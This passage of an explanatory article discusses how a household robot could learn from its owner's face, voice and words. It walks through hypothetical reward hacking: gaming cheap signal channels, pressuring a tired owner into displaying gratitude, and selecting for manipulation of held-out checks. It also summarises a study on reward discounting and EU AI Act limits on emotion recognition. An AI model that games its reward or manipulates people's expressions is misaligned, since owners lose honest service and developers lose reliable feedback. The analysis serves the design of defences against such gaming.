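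Using the middle of the three readings would cut false vetoes to about 3%, because two readings would have to be wrong. But the robot would then need to game only two channels. Suppose gaming the face takes 2 units of effort, the voice 4 and the words 9, while honest work takes 10. Honest work is then easier than gaming all three channels, which takes 15, but harder than gaming the face and voice, which takes 6. The lowest reading therefore protects the owner from gaming, but the middle one doesn't. A developer has to decide whether false vetoes or gamed approval would do more harm, and might use the lowest reading before the robot does something irreversible and the middle one for everyday learning.

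### Discounting reward when estimates disagree

Where MIRD keeps several possible rewards open, a simpler method reduces the reward whenever estimates of it disagree. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, combines two kinds of disagreement: between several estimates of an action's value inside the agent, and between people who rate the action. The formula is:

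adjusted value = average value / (1 + λ × (α × disagreement in the agent + β × disagreement among raters))

Disagreement is the standard deviation of the estimates. Singha mostly set λ to 2 and α and β to 0.5, so the denominator is 1 plus the two disagreements. An action with an average value of 4 and disagreements of 1 and 2 has an adjusted value of 4 / 4 = 1. The agent would prefer an action with an average value of 2 and no disagreement.

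Singha tested this in small grids where an agent could walk to a goal worth 10 points or stop at traps that gave 4 points but counted against its true objective. In the largest grid, a standard agent visited traps about 4,290 times in its last 100 episodes, while the agent with discounting visited them 274 times. In a smaller grid, using only the disagreement inside the agent cut visits from 16 to 4 per episode, and using both kinds of disagreement cut them to nearly zero.

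The experiment gives less evidence that the agent did its job. In the largest grid, its average reward was 1.2, compared with 166 for the standard agent. Singha explains that the agent was avoiding the traps' rewards on purpose, which accounts for most of the drop. But walking directly to the goal would have earned about 8 points after step penalties, which suggests that the agent often failed to reach it.

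The method assumes that the reward is most likely to be wrong where estimates disagree. Singha's experiment made that true by design, because the raters were simulated and one of them gave much more erratic scores at traps than elsewhere. Singha accepts that real people's ratings may behave differently and that too much caution can prevent useful exploration.

In the kitchen, the assumption can fail by favoring manipulation over honest improvement. Suppose a developer treats the owner's words and face as two raters, and the robot's own estimates agree. After an honest improvement, a tired owner's words score 6 and their face scores 2. The average is 4 and the disagreement is 2.8, so the adjusted value is about 1. After a remark that makes it awkward not to be grateful, both channels score 4 with no disagreement, so the adjusted value is 4 and the robot learns to pressure the owner into showing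 gratitude.

Another problem is that disagreement can make a probably harmful action look better. If an action has an average value of −4 and the disagreements add up to 3, its adjusted value is −1. Singha's guarantee that more disagreement lowers the adjusted value covers only positive averages, so a developer would need a different formula for actions that people might dislike.

### Checks that the robot isn't trained on

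All these rules still reward the robot for the readings. A developer could instead keep one channel out of training and use it only as a check. Suppose the robot's reward depends on the owner's words and face, while the developer separately records whether the mugs stay in their new place. If the reward rises for three months but the owner moves the mugs back as often as before, the robot is probably gaming the words, the face or the software.

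The check works only if the held-out channel responds to real approval and not to the same tricks. Voice would be a poor choice, because a joke that makes the owner smile will probably make them sound happier too. The mugs are better, though they can't reveal displeasure in an owner who puts up with a bad layout.

Developers can also spoil the check by using it too often. Suppose they train 20 versions of the robot, all equally good, and release the one with the best result on the held-out channel. If each result has a typical error of 1 point, the winner will score on average almost 1.9 points above its true quality by luck alone. If the versions also differ in how well they manipulate the held-out channel, choosing the winner selects for manipulation even though no version was trained on that channel. The developers need another check, used only once, to test the version they have chosen.

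Another option is to change when and how the owner gives a verdict. Asking a week later gives the owner's amusement time to fade and the owner time to look for the colander. Having someone other than the robot ask in private removes some of the pressure to be kind. This assumes that the owner's later opinion is closer to what the robot should aim for, and that the owner believes the answer is private.

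A delayed verdict is harder to learn from. If the robot makes 30 changes in a week and the owner gives the week a 6 out of 10, the robot can't tell which changes helped. Asking about one randomly chosen change each week would fix that, but it would take more than six months to cover all 30. The delay also gives the robot a week to talk the owner into liking the result.

Privacy is difficult in a home with one person, because the robot knows whose complaint it is. Developers with many users can protect each of them by asking every owner to toss a coin in secret, answer "I disliked it" if it lands heads, and tell the truth if it lands tails. If 60% of owners answer "I disliked it", about 50% of all owners did so because the coin landed heads. The other 10% were telling the truth, and they come from the half who got tails, so the true rate of dislike is about 20%. A single "I disliked it" doesn't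 reveal what that owner thinks, so the method can help improve a product used in thousands of kitchens but can't show one robot whether its own owner is dissatisfied.

### Where European law forbids reading emotions

Article 5(1)(f) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits using AI systems, including these models, to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* gives two reasons for the ban. Employees and students have little power to object, and the Act's preamble raises doubts about the science because such systems have limited reliability and generalise poorly.

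The ban covers most of what a reward model would infer from a face or voice. The preamble lists satisfaction as an emotion, and the European Commission's guidelines treat attitudes as equivalent to emotions, so a developer is unlikely to avoid the ban by calling satisfaction "approval". Software is allowed to detect that an employee is smiling, but not to infer from the smile that the employee is pleased. It is unclear whether the ban also covers intentions, such as wanting to leave a job, though the Dutch data protection authority thinks it does.

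The ban applies only to inferences from biometric data, meaning data about a person's physical or behavioural characteristics, and the guidelines exclude emotions inferred from written text. An employer may therefore use a chatbot to detect frustration in typed messages without breaching this ban, though other laws may still apply. A system that analyses only a transcript of speech seems closer to the permitted case, but the Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear how the ban treats a meeting transcriber that can also infer emotions.

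The exceptions are narrow. The medical exception covers certified devices for uses such as therapy, but not general monitoring of stress or burnout. The safety exception covers threats to life and health but not to property, so a company couldn't use it to protect a robot's cargo. Developers also can't reuse data collected under an exception for another purpose, which would rule out training a reward model on recordings from a safety camera. Physical states such as pain and tiredness don't count as emotions, so a system may still check whether a pilot is falling asleep.

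The ban does not cover customers. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* gives the example of a call centre, which the ban prevents from tracking its employees' emotions by voice, but not its customers'. Data protection law can still prevent the tracking of customers. In a 2022 case, the Hungarian data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in recorded voices, and found that the bank had breached the rights of both customers and employees.

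The law generally allows a household robot to infer its owner's feelings at home. But the guidelines define a workplace as any physical or virtual space where people work, so the owner's kitchen is also the cleaner's workplace. A robot that inferred from the cleaner's face whether they liked the new cupboards would probably fall under the ban.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the Commission's guidelines aren't binding, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Authorities have been able to enforce the ban since 2 August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to another article in the Future of Privacy Forum's series.

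The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July 2026, left this ban in place. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, the law withdrew nothing that already applied. But it delayed the duties for many high-risk systems by 16 months, to December 2027. These systems include emotion recognition outside work and education, so a developer of household robots has more time to comply.

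COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that the Act's transparency rules, including the duty to tell people about emotion recognition, were not delayed and have applied since 2 August 2026. People who encounter a permitted system in Europe should therefore know that it is inferring their emotions, and may behave differently.

### When people know that a machine is reading them

Disclosure can make expressions more useful. An owner who knows that a frown stops the robot can frown deliberately instead of finding the words while carrying a hot pan. Suppose the owner used to frown at 20% of the changes they disliked and 10% of those they liked, and now frowns at 80% and 5%. A frown used to be twice as likely when they disliked a change as when they liked it, and is now 16 times as likely.

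Telling people about the camera can also make their smiles less informative. Suppose the same owner smiled at 60% of the changes they liked and 30% of those they disliked, a likelihood ratio of 2. If they start smiling to encourage the robot, those figures might rise to 90% and 75%, reducing the ratio to 1.2. A robot that still used the old ratio would overestimate approval each time the owner smiled. Its developers would have to measure the ratios again using recordings made after people were told about the camera.

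People may also put on expressions to get their way. Suppose two people share the kitchen, and one discovers that scowling makes the robot return the spice rack to the counter. Under the lowest-channel rule, that person can veto any change by scowling, while the other, who reacts mildly, loses every disagreement. The robot could limit this by learning how often each person's scowl precedes an action that takes some effort, such as moving the rack back themselves. Someone who scowls at every change but never moves anything would gradually lose the veto.
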